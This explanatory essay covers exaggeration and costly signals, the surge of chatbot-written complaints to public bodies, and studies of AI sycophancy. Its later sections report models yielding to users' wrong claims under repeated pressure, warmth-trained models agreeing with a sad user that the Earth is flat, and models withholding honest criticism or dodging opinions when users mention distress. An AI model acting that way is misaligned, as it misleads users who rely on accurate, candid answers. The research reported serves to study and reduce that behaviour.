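Some signals are more believable because they are harder to fake. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) observes that people usually communicate in several ways at once, and that only some of these ways let them mislead others effortlessly. A tenant can easily write "unbearable", but faking a photograph of the mould or staying at home all day for an inspector takes more effort.

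A signal that is hard to send is useful only if it is harder for people who have less reason to send it. Waiting on hold for an hour shows that a caller cares, but an hour is much harder to spare for someone with two jobs than for someone who is retired. A system that took long waits as proof of strong feeling would favour people with free time.

Tone is a weak signal of how strongly a user feels. A shaking voice may be hard to fake convincingly, but an assistant that receives only text cannot hear it. Adding capitals and exclamation marks takes almost no effort, and a chatbot can write the whole angry message. Evidence about the problem, such as a photograph or a temperature reading, is usually better, although it shows what is at stake rather than how the person feels.

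### Reputation

People who will need help again have a reason to protect their credibility. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) reviews earlier research in which repeated interactions partly restored informative communication, as people built reputations and considered their long-term interests.

Reputation discourages exaggeration only if:

chance of being caught × later loss > gain now

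Suppose a tenant would gain 2 by calling a dripping tap a flood but, if caught, would lose 3 from being doubted in future. The tenant has a reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught is greater than two-thirds. A tenant who is moving out next week loses nothing from being doubted later, and neither does a customer who can open a new account.

An assistant can keep a fair record of whether a returning user's factual claims were accurate, but not of whether their feelings were real. A plumber can find that there was no flood, but nobody can check whether the tenant was only slightly upset. If the assistant distrusted everyone who often sounded upset, it would penalize expressive people and people who had a lot go wrong, such as a tenant who reported four leaks in a month and did have four.

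### Giving users less reason to exaggerate

How closely users' interests match a system's depends partly on how the system uses their answers. A patient in an emergency department may be seen sooner by reporting more pain. But if a nurse uses the same patient's answer to choose the dose of a strong drug, the patient usually has good reason not to exaggerate, because too high a dose is dangerous. In the cheap-talk game, *b* would be large when the answer affects how soon the patient is seen and small when it determines the dose.

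A user who asks an assistant to help plan the week is in much the same position as the patient choosing a dose, because saying that every task is urgent would only produce a worse plan. An assistant can therefore usually take strong feelings at face value when the answer affects nobody else and the user wants it to be accurate. It should be more careful when the user might have another purpose, such as getting a refund or persuading the assistant to agree that their landlord is wrong.

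The people who run a system can sometimes discourage exaggeration by changing what the system offers. If an angry complaint about a faulty boiler brings cash, anyone might want to send one, but an early visit from an engineer appeals mostly to people whose boilers are faulty. This works only when the help is of little use to people without the problem, so it would not prevent exaggeration over a refund or a place in a queue.

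In the flatmates' case, the assistant could offer a quieter bedroom at the back of the flat to anyone the noise would keep awake. An early riser who would lose sleep would have good reason to accept, while the flatmate who merely disapproves of late nights would gain little from moving. The offer would not work as well if the back bedroom were also the largest, because either of them might then want it.

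## What changes when chatbots write the complaints?

A long, careful letter of complaint used to take an evening to write. Anyone could use strong words, but a reader could reasonably assume that few people would spend an evening on something trivial. Chatbots have removed most of that effort. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that appealing against a council tax band now takes "one click and about 12p". Repeating a demand is also easier, since a chatbot can reword it every morning.

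### An evening's work

Suppose 200 people have a problem with their council. Stakes and effort are measured in the same units, and each person complains if their stakes are greater than the effort of writing. Half write easily, so a letter takes 10 units of effort. The other half have weak English, dyslexia or two jobs, so a letter takes 80. In both halves, the stakes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A chatbot then cuts the effort to 2 for everyone.

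| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from people who write easily | 90 | 98 |
| Complaints from people who find writing hard | 20 | 98 |
| Complaints with stakes above 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Share of all complaints with stakes above 50 | 64% | 51% |

With chatbots, the council hears from 30 more people with serious problems, all of whom find writing hard. It also has 56 more minor complaints to read. A complaint is now weak evidence that much is at stake, because the average stakes behind a complaint fall from 61 to 51, close to the average of 50 for all 200 people.

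Even without chatbots, a clumsy letter was better evidence of a serious problem than a fluent one, because people who found writing hard complained only when their stakes were above 80. The council could easily have concluded the opposite if it was impressed by good writing.

### Do better-written complaints win more?

Firms seem to respond to good writing. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent between 2015 and 2024 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency that forwards complaints to financial firms and publishes the outcomes. They estimate that using a language model raised the chance of relief, such as a refund or a change to a loan, by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

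The complaints do not record who used a chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) explain that they ran a commercial detection tool and counted only complaints it scored as at least 99 per cent likely to be AI-written. Almost no complaints reached that score before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but 9.8 per cent did in March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief for 49.3 per cent of the complaints counted as AI-written and 39.9 per cent of those that looked human-written.

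That gap does not prove that the chatbots helped, because the people who used them may have had stronger cases. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects whether people get relief only by affecting whether they use a chatbot. Suppose two towns differ only in how comfortable people are writing English. In one town, chatbots write 10 per cent of complaints and firms give relief for 40 per cent. In the other, chatbots write 20 per cent and firms give relief for 40.7 per cent. The extra 10 points of chatbot use brought an extra 0.7 points of relief, so using a chatbot must have raised a person's chance of relief by about 7 points.

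The real analysis relied on how many households in each ZIP code had no internet connection and how many people there were likely to have limited English. The first step predicted AI use from these two features, along with income, education, employment and the type and date of the complaint. The second step estimated the effect of AI use on relief, correcting for the part of people's AI use that the first step had failed to predict, since that part might reflect hidden differences between them.

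The method fails if language affects relief in some other way, for instance because firms ignore badly written letters. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, the language figure did not predict relief. Internet access predicted it slightly, but using the language figure alone gave almost the same estimate of AI's effect.

This check supports the estimate, but if areas with weaker English did no worse before ChatGPT, it is unclear what disadvantage the chatbots removed. The language figure may be too crude to show a disadvantage, because it counts everyone who speaks another language at home, including many who write English well. The published paper has better evidence of one, since it found that people who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use a language model.

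Three experiments with 1,010 people in total tested whether the writing itself made the difference. In one, 301 people read real complaints and rated how likely they were to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the content the same. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, which is about half the 0.55-point gap that a pilot study found between complaints firms had paid out on and those they had rejected. An experiment with 400 people who had worked in finance had similar results.

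AI-written complaints initially came mostly from areas with weaker English, contrary to the usual pattern in which better-off people get new technology first. The differences had largely gone by 2024. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used 687,241 complaints to the same bureau. A longer account of this research, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that within highly urban areas, language models helped write 21.4 per cent of complaints from less-educated places and 17.8 per cent from more-educated ones by the third quarter of 2024. Because these figures are for areas, not individuals, the people using chatbots in a less-educated area may still be its graduates.

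### Feelings the writer did not express

Chatbots can also change how strongly a person seems to feel. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked three language models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models increased the use of positive words by 37 to 54 per cent and of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent. When the students revised their own essays, their use of these words typically changed by less than 5 per cent. The models also removed about half of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal even though their vocabulary was more emotional.

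The researchers measured emotion by counting words from a standard list, so readers may not have found the revised essays more emotional. Complaints may also differ from essays, and users can ask for a particular tone. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), finance complaints became less emotional when a model rewrote them in a plain, polite style.

When a chatbot writes a complaint, the tone depends partly on the chatbot. In the equation *shown* = *a* + *b* × *felt*, a chatbot that adds emotional words to every letter raises *a* for its users, so people who write their own letters look calmer. A chatbot that gives every letter the same tone brings *b* close to zero, so tone reveals almost nothing about feeling. A more helpful chatbot would ask how bad the problem is and choose words to match. Reserved and expressive users would then have a similar *b*.

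There is some evidence that heavy chatbot use makes the views people express more neutral. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote alone. A person who cares a great deal about a problem could send a letter full of strong adjectives without quite saying what they want.

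### The "AI clog"

In November 2026, the Guardian reported that AI-written complaints were swamping British public bodies. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), a senior caseworker for the Labour Party said that AI had played some part in half of the emails they received. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes an "AI clog" in which complaints have become longer and more numerous while budgets have stayed the same. Thomas (2026) reports for Nation.Cymru that Newport's council faces a growing "wave" of such complaints. *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the council has rewritten its complaints policy in response.

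The length of complaints can be as much of a problem as their number. Harris (2026) writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has received AI-written replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. These extreme replies came from paid representatives rather than ordinary customers, and contained many errors.

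*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain. It identifies 84 likely cases in 11 countries. Requests became more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. In nearly all of them, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves, so there is little sign yet of software agents filing complaints on their own.

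The study included only cases in which officials or another reputable source had blamed AI, and officials can be wrong. Some of the surges also began before ChatGPT. For these reasons, the researchers make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused.

The same uncertainty affects the British figures. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints that English councils have failed to resolve, received 27,625 in 2025–26, 33 per cent more than the year before. Its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* attributes the rise to failing services and lost public confidence, and does not mention AI. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), by the ombudsman for the English NHS and UK government departments, lists AI as one of several causes of rising demand and says that nobody yet understands these causes well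 enough.

### Are the extra complaints any good?

If chatbots were mostly producing weak complaints, ombudsmen should be upholding a smaller share of complaints. The usual uphold rates leave out too many complaints to show this. The *Review of Local Government Complaints 2024-2025* gives a rate of 83 per cent, but only for the 4,298 complaints that the ombudsman investigated. The ombudsman decided 19,660 complaints altogether, so it upheld about 18 per cent of them. If staff turned away thousands of weak AI-written complaints at the first stage, the 83 per cent rate would not change.

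In Scotland, the rate fell from 86 per cent in 2024–25 to 81 per cent in 2025–26, according to PHSO and SPSO's *2025-26 Complaints statistics*. But the newer figure covers only 163 investigations, so five points is about eight cases.

LGSCO reports that complaints which councils had already dealt with properly rose by 20 per cent in 2025–26, while complaints overall rose by 33 per cent. This is weak evidence that most of the extra complaints were not pointless, although the ombudsman may not have assessed all of them yet.

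None of these figures separates AI-written complaints from the rest. *Generative complaints*, which obtained monthly data from a dozen UK complaints bodies, says that none of them seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI. In German social courts, where claims rose by 55 per cent in 2025, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. Legal Ombudsman research, reported by Rose (2026) in Legal Futures, found that AI was more likely to influence people not to complain than to complain.

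### Fairer letters and longer queues

The argument that chatbots remove an unfair advantage is most convincing when somebody has to answer every complaint. American financial firms must respond to the complaints the bureau forwards, so someone with a good case and poor English mainly needs a better letter. Shin and colleagues suggest that language models can act as an "equalizer" for this reason. Harris says AI can also help vulnerable people, and people with neurodevelopmental conditions, describe complicated experiences.

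But the American estimate comes from a period when a strict test detected AI in fewer than a tenth of complaints. Some of the benefit may have come from standing out among worse letters, and that part would shrink as everyone's letters improved. People who still write without AI could then be at a disadvantage. Many of them may lack an internet connection, since the researchers found fewer AI-written complaints in areas where more households were offline.

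The argument that chatbots destroy a useful signal is stronger when staff cannot read everything promptly. People already wait an average of 67 days for the NHS and government ombudsman to assess a complaint, and every needlessly long letter adds to the wait for others. Yet the signal was never very good, because it depended on people's fluency and free time as well as on how much was at stake. Evidence can replace much of it. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that polished AI submissions make the Property Ombudsman's adjudicators focus on evidence instead of presentation, which would have been fairer all along. The extra reading is harder to deal with, and most of the proposed remedies would exclude some people.

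| Response | What it could reduce | Who could lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Number of complaints | People with little money |
| A limit on complaints per person | Repeated complaints | People with many real problems |
| Length limits | Reading time | People with complicated cases who write without a chatbot |
| Structured forms | Reading time and missing facts | People whose problem does not fit the boxes |
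| AI triage | Waiting time | People whose wording leads the software to the wrong decision |

Governments can introduce fees quickly, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mainly deter people who are poorer or less confident with technology. In the example of the 200 people, suppose a fee brought the total burden of complaining back to 10 for the better-off half and 80 for the poorer half. Complaints would fall from 196 back to 110, and 30 serious cases would go unheard because of income rather than writing ability.

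Length limits would do little to discourage people who use chatbots, which can easily shorten a letter. Structured forms are more promising because they collect the same facts from everyone, including people who would not have thought to mention them. They still need a free-text box for problems nobody anticipated, such as a hallway lamp that causes migraines.

AI triage could shorten the wait without charging anyone, but it can make arbitrary decisions. Priest had models rewrite 1,000 finance complaints in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, locations, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, another remedy or nothing. Complaints in styles associated with older, more educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but no gap in monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts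 mattered at least 49 times as much as style.

Individual decisions were less reassuring, because two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded those an audit had flagged. In one system, the model used to rewrite the complaint explained 47 per cent of the variation between versions, while the background it imitated explained about 1.6 per cent. A person's choice of chatbot could therefore matter more than their education or class.

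Priest also tried putting every complaint into one standard style before the decision. This nearly eliminated the gaps by education and class in one system's decisions, but reversed two of the gaps in another's. It did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent.

Some of the public bodies that Schmitz and colleagues studied have responded with AI tools of their own, including software that analyses the sentiment of comments on local plans. If chatbots add emotional words to those comments, the software will partly measure how many residents used a chatbot.

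Public bodies could also reduce the need to complain. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* recommends finding problems that many people share and fixing them collectively. If 300 tenants report the same broken heating system, one repair and one public notice would help all of them, as well as tenants who never wrote. This would do less for a tenant with an unusual problem, who would still need somebody to read their letter.

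## Should an AI's answer change when a user insists?

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer may repeat their demand, write in capitals or say they are certain. Whether the chatbot should change its answer depends mostly on what the user is insisting on.

### A colour and a dose

If an assistant recommends green for a user's bedroom and the user replies, "I hate this colour," the assistant should recommend a different one. The aim was to find a colour the user would enjoy living with, and the user knows more about that than the assistant does.

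Suppose a user asks whether they can take twice the usual dose of a painkiller. The assistant says no, and the user replies, "I am certain this dose is safe." The user's certainty does not make the dose safe, because the drug will affect their liver in the same way whatever they believe.

A simple way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the right answer depends on how the user feels. The best colour for a bedroom does, and strength of feeling matters too. Someone who hates green should have another colour even if green paint is half price, while someone who slightly prefers blue might rather save the money. But one clear statement of that feeling should be enough.

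Many requests contain both a preference and a factual claim. A user might love a wall paint, want it for the bathroom and insist that steam won't damage it. The assistant should accept the colour and still warn that the paint will probably peel. If the user goes ahead, the assistant can help work out how many tins to buy without agreeing that the paint will last.

People can be wrong about themselves, especially about what they will do. A user who insists that they will use a rowing machine every morning is making a prediction, and if they have abandoned three gym memberships, that is evidence against it. The assistant can mention this history, but the user still decides whether to buy the machine.

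### What a repetition is worth

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat giving in to a user on a factual question as a mistake in weighing evidence. Language models constantly revise their answers in response to what they read in a conversation, which is usually helpful. On this view, a model is sycophantic about a fact when it gives the user's bare assertion more weight as evidence than it deserves.

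Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much weight to give new evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the evidence is equally likely either way, this ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change the odds.

Suppose the assistant initially gives the dose a 10 per cent chance of being safe, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose 60 per cent of users would say they were certain if the dose were safe, and 30 per cent would say so if it were not. A user who claims to be certain is then twice as likely to do so if the dose is safe, so the claim doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 per cent.

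When an assistant disagrees with a user, the user may repeat the claim in capitals. Most people who have just said they are certain will say it again when contradicted, whether or not they are right. If 84 per cent of those who are right and 80 per cent of those who are wrong do so, users who are right are only 1.05 times as likely to repeat the claim, so the repetition is very weak evidence that it is true.

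| What the assistant has just learned | Ratio | Chance that the dose is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | | 10% |
| The user is certain | 2 | 18% |
| The user is still certain, in capitals | 1.05 | 19% |
| A photograph of a specialist's prescription for this dose | 30 | 88% |

If the assistant instead treated every message as fresh evidence with a ratio of 2, four messages would raise the chance from 10 to 64 per cent, even though the user said nothing new after the first. The prescription changes the chance far more than any amount of repetition should. Even so, a 12 per cent chance of an unsafe dose is too high to ignore, so the assistant should still suggest calling the pharmacist.

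### When insistence carries information

When a user repeats a claim, the repetition is stronger evidence if mistaken people would usually back down. Suppose the assistant's timetable shows a bus stop outside the user's house, but the user insists that the council removed it last month. The user walks past the spot every day, so even their first statement deserves a lot of weight. Their second adds some evidence, because someone who was only guessing would probably have accepted the timetable.

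Insistence may point to a fact the user has left out, so the assistant should ask whether there is one. A user who is certain about a dose may have tablets of half the usual strength, or a doctor who chose the dose after a blood test. Mentioning the blood test once, even in passing, gives the assistant better evidence than writing "I AM CERTAIN" five times.

It is reasonable for an assistant to check its work whenever a user objects, however strongly, because assistants make mistakes. If the check confirms the answer, repeated objections without new information are not a reason to change it.

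Disputes about values are harder because there may be nothing to look up. A user who insists that euthanasia is always wrong has settled what they believe, and perhaps which charity they should support, but not what everyone else should believe. The assistant can help them write a speech for their side, and it should take new arguments seriously. But if it declares them right on the fourth message without having heard a new argument, it is responding to their persistence.

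Some choices belong only partly to the user. A user's hatred of a paint colour carries less weight when the paint is for a shared hallway, because the neighbours have preferences too, and an assistant that serves them all needs some rule for balancing those preferences. Similarly, an adult can accept a risk of side effects for themselves, but insisting on a higher dose for someone else doesn't mean that person has consented.

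### Eight models under pressure

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how models respond when users insist on these different kinds of question. The researchers put 200 questions to eight language models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. They switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models can do before they answer.

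In each four-turn conversation, the user first asked a question without hinting at an answer, then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time, from "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X" to a plea for the model to confirm it. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

The researchers repeated this for every question under 13 kinds of pressure. One was plain repetition, eight added a bad argument (such as a claim to twenty years' expertise or a false statement that the model had already agreed), and four added a feeling (joy, despair, a shift from joy to despair, or a shift from anxiety to relief). Two other models then judged whether each reply endorsed the answer being pushed. In a sample of 120 replies on which these judges agreed, the majority of three human annotators matched their verdict on 118.

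The main measure was how often a model that had not endorsed the pushed answer at the start did so at the end.

| Kind of question | Example of what the user pushed | Conversations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue disproves the pushed answer | The Swede's colour is red | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where 4 to 16 clues are needed to disprove it | The Dane owns the dog | 29.7% |
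| Quantities nobody has established | A certain galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | Abortion should be legal in nearly all circumstances | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath would be better tonight than a slow walk | 77.0% |

The established facts included 12 simple clinical ones, such as the number of the American mental health crisis line. No model yielded in more than 5.8 per cent of conversations about these. This is reassuring about the dose, at least when the model can reliably give the right answer.

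The puzzles came in pairs that had identical clues and differed only in the final question. In one version, a single clue contradicted the user's answer. In the other, the model had to combine several clues to see that the answer was impossible. All eight models gave in to the user more often on the harder version, and when they had to combine 12 or 16 clues, they gave in 48 per cent of the time.

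Yang and colleagues then divided the hard puzzles by whether a model could reliably solve them without pressure. Models gave in during 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could not. Most of these concessions therefore happened when the model had no good answer of its own and followed the user, the only party that sounded sure.

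If so, giving models more opportunity to work out the answer should help, and in this experiment it did. The researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning. The share of hard puzzles Luna solved at the first attempt rose from 24 to 98 per cent. Concessions on these puzzles fell to zero for both models, from 19.2 per cent for Sonnet and 12.5 per cent for Luna. Sonnet's improvement is exaggerated because it failed to finish some of the largest puzzles within its limit. In the conversations it completed at both reasoning settings, its concessions fell by 7.8 percentage points.

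Reasoning may help less with facts that a model cannot derive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real web searches, sometimes adding that the user believed the wrong answer. Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain". But when they were uncertain at first, it made them more likely to adopt the user's mistake, and Qwen did so 56 per cent of the time. A model can solve a puzzle from the information it contains, but when the model doesn't know a fact, reasoning may only lead it towards the user's guess.

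### The tone of the push

The kind of pressure made very little difference. Across all the questions, plain repetition led to agreement in 15.0 per cent of conversations, bad arguments in 12.9 per cent and emotional messages in 13.2 per cent. When Yang and colleagues compared the same models on the same questions, adding an emotion lowered agreement by about 3 points. Telling the model that disagreeing meant it didn't care about helping was one of the least effective tactics.

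Of the concessions still in place at the end, 84 per cent first appeared after the first push and only 7 per cent after the third. So a user whose first push fails is unlikely to succeed by trying again, at least in a conversation this short.

These results cover only strong feelings expressed calmly. Each emotional message added one sentence, such as "I feel hopeless about this", and none expressed anger or used capitals. The users were scripted, the conversations were in English, and the models ran without the background instructions that companies usually give a customer-facing assistant.

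Much of the agreement on personal choices may be what a good assistant should do, even though 77 per cent looks alarming next to 1.3 per cent on facts. A user who has said three times that they want the bath has shown which option they prefer. But other choices in this group also affected other people. One user wanted to mute a draining friend for a week instead of telling the friend how they felt, which may not achieve what the user hopes.

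The judges counted a reply as agreement only if the model recommended the option or endorsed it as the right one. Affirming the user's right to decide was not enough. Some models were much more likely than others to leave the decision to the user without praising it. Grok 4.3 ended up endorsing 39 per cent of the choices users pushed for, while Gemini 3 Flash endorsed 99.5 per cent.

A change in the user's mood did affect one model's advice. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 85 per cent of personal choices after a joyful first push, but only 30 per cent after the second, when the user had become worried. When the user had been in despair throughout, it endorsed 72 per cent after the second push. The lower rate for users who became worried might be sensible, since a person whose mood about a plan is getting worse may be having second thoughts, but the experiment can't show whether the model changed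 its advice for that reason.

### Warm models and sad users

A model's training can make it more responsive to feelings, including on questions of fact. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024 to sound warmer. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, adding empathy and validation but keeping the content the same, and then trained the models on the rewritten replies.

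The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They asked questions both plain and with short personal statements added. On the plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, compared with the originals |
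|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |

In one example, a user who was feeling down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected them, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. Anger and happiness, unlike sadness, did not clearly change the gap between the warm and original models.

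The warmth itself, rather than further training in general, probably made the models less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, they did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also made them less accurate, though the effect was weaker and less consistent. Most warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests might not notice the problem.

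The warm models' extra errors are compatible with the finding that adding emotional pressure to repetition had no further effect, because Yang and colleagues tested newer, general-purpose models that nobody had retrained to be especially warm. The two studies suggest that models need not become less accurate when a user is sad, but that a company building a companion or counselling app could easily cause this loss of accuracy by accident. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the best-known model in the warmth study, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

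### Firm or merely stubborn

A developer could stop a model from giving in by making it ignore all objections. That would protect users who are wrong about a dose, but the model would also ignore correct objections, such as a user's correction about a bus stop. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in current models.

Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered multiple-choice questions that came with a claim that a particular option was correct. Sometimes the claim came from the user, and sometimes from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. On questions the models could answer correctly alone, they followed a credible source's false claim far more often than the user's. The higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they followed it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

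This is roughly how a system that weighs evidence should behave, and it improves on some older models. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models and found that they agreed with a user's wrong opinion 64 per cent of the time on average. Agreement barely changed when the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. This supports the view that the models gave the user's claim too much weight as evidence, although a habit of agreeing learned in training might also persist when the user won't see the answer.

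Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. This trade-off appeared when the researchers included questions that a model had initially got wrong and the user or a source then suggested the right answer. Opus adopted the user's suggestion only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet. It adopted even a credible source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet.

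Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar drawback, as they made models less likely to follow reliable sources as well as users. Liu and colleagues found that such instructions also sometimes changed their Chinese models' correct answers to "uncertain". A clear correction helps a user who insists on a wrong dose more than a noncommittal answer does.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in two small models, each governed by billions of numbers. They set to zero the 1,000 numbers that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and accepting valid corrections therefore seem to depend partly on the same numbers, at least in these models. Tests of sycophancy should include users who are right, because otherwise a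 model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model may sympathize with a user's view, but it should not change its position solely to agree.

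Under the same version, models should give people the information they need to make informed decisions, and should follow their instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update also added examples of how to acknowledge distressed users' feelings without reinforcing their ungrounded beliefs. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

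Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, to avoid flattery, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone chooses something legal but risky, Claude can express concern and still leave the decision to them.

Both companies therefore distinguish between the colour and the dose. It is harder to write a rule for how much a user's confidence or claimed expertise should count when the assistant cannot check it. Shapira and colleagues leave this open but suggest that it depends on the assistant's role and the stakes. If a user wrongly insists that a film came out in 1994, agreeing does little harm. If a user says they are a nurse and insists on a dose, the assistant could accept that they probably are one and still ask them to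 check the label.

The companies' models also behave differently despite the similar rules. In tests by Yang and colleagues with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 came round to the user's side on 2 per cent of contested policies and 44 per cent of personal choices. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 17 per cent and 91 per cent. A user who asks both models whether to mute a friend, and insists on the same answer, may therefore get agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna but not from Claude Sonnet 5.

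## Does showing distress get a user better help?

A user deciding whether to mute a draining friend can't look up the answer, so an assistant helps most by giving an honest opinion. It may be less likely to give one if the user mentions that they have been lonely. But distress can mean that someone is in danger, and an assistant that ignored it then would fail them badly.

### The juror

In a post on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college. The juror kept quiet and pushed the other jurors during deliberations, and the defendant got 18 years. A language model asked to evaluate the juror called this behavior highly unethical and potentially illegal. When researchers presented the same post as a user's own message, the model said it might have been better to disclose the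 connection. When they added that the user had been feeling sad, it said that feelings about the outcome were natural.

The example comes from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 200 such posts. The researchers first asked each model to judge each post as a stranger's story, using five differently worded requests, and took the majority verdict. They then gave the model the same text as the user's own message, with no request attached. Another model labelled whether each reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly, and on a sample its labels largely matched those of three human annotators.

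All seven models were easier on the user than on strangers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 per cent of the critical judgments it had made about strangers, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3 per cent. Claude never blamed the user after clearing the stranger, and Llama did so about 4 per cent of the time.

Some of this gap may exist because only the first version asked for an evaluation. The gap shows that models judge users and strangers differently, but the verdict on the stranger could be the worse one. Claude blamed the stranger in 94 per cent of posts and Qwen in 58 per cent, so either at least one model was often wrong or the cases were close.

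The effect of emotion is easier to interpret, because the model was replying to the user in both conditions. Li and colleagues added a background note saying that the user had recently been feeling, for example, lonely or joyful. On average, loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8, so mentioning any feeling seems to make models withhold more criticism. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 points, depending on the emotion. Claude changed little in response to the background note, but its share of withheld criticism rose by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

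### A gentler tone or a different verdict

Suppose a lonely user told a friend's secret at a party, and the friend has stopped calling. An assistant could reply, "That sounds like a miserable month," and stop there. Or it could add, "I do think you hurt her, and an apology might help." Both replies are kind, but the longer one also suggests a way to get the friend back. A lonely user may lose more than a user with plenty of other friends if the assistant leaves out its opinion.

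Li and colleagues measured the tone of replies separately from their verdict. Information about the user's emotional state made replies more empathetic in all 49 combinations of model and emotion, and significantly more hedged in 35 of them. Replies that disagreed with the user were often empathetic too, but the most empathetic replies took no position.

This kind of evasion was common in a second test, which used 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. When users were emotional, models that had disagreed with them rarely switched to agreeing and more often stopped giving an opinion. The share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no opinion rose by 63 percentage points when the prompt showed that the user had been angry, and by 58 points when it showed distress. Some models restated the user's view and added that the issue was complex, while others talked about the user's feelings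 or asked a question that changed the subject. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. It may be harder to notice than flattery, because a reply that includes "I hear you" and mentions several perspectives can seem thoughtful.

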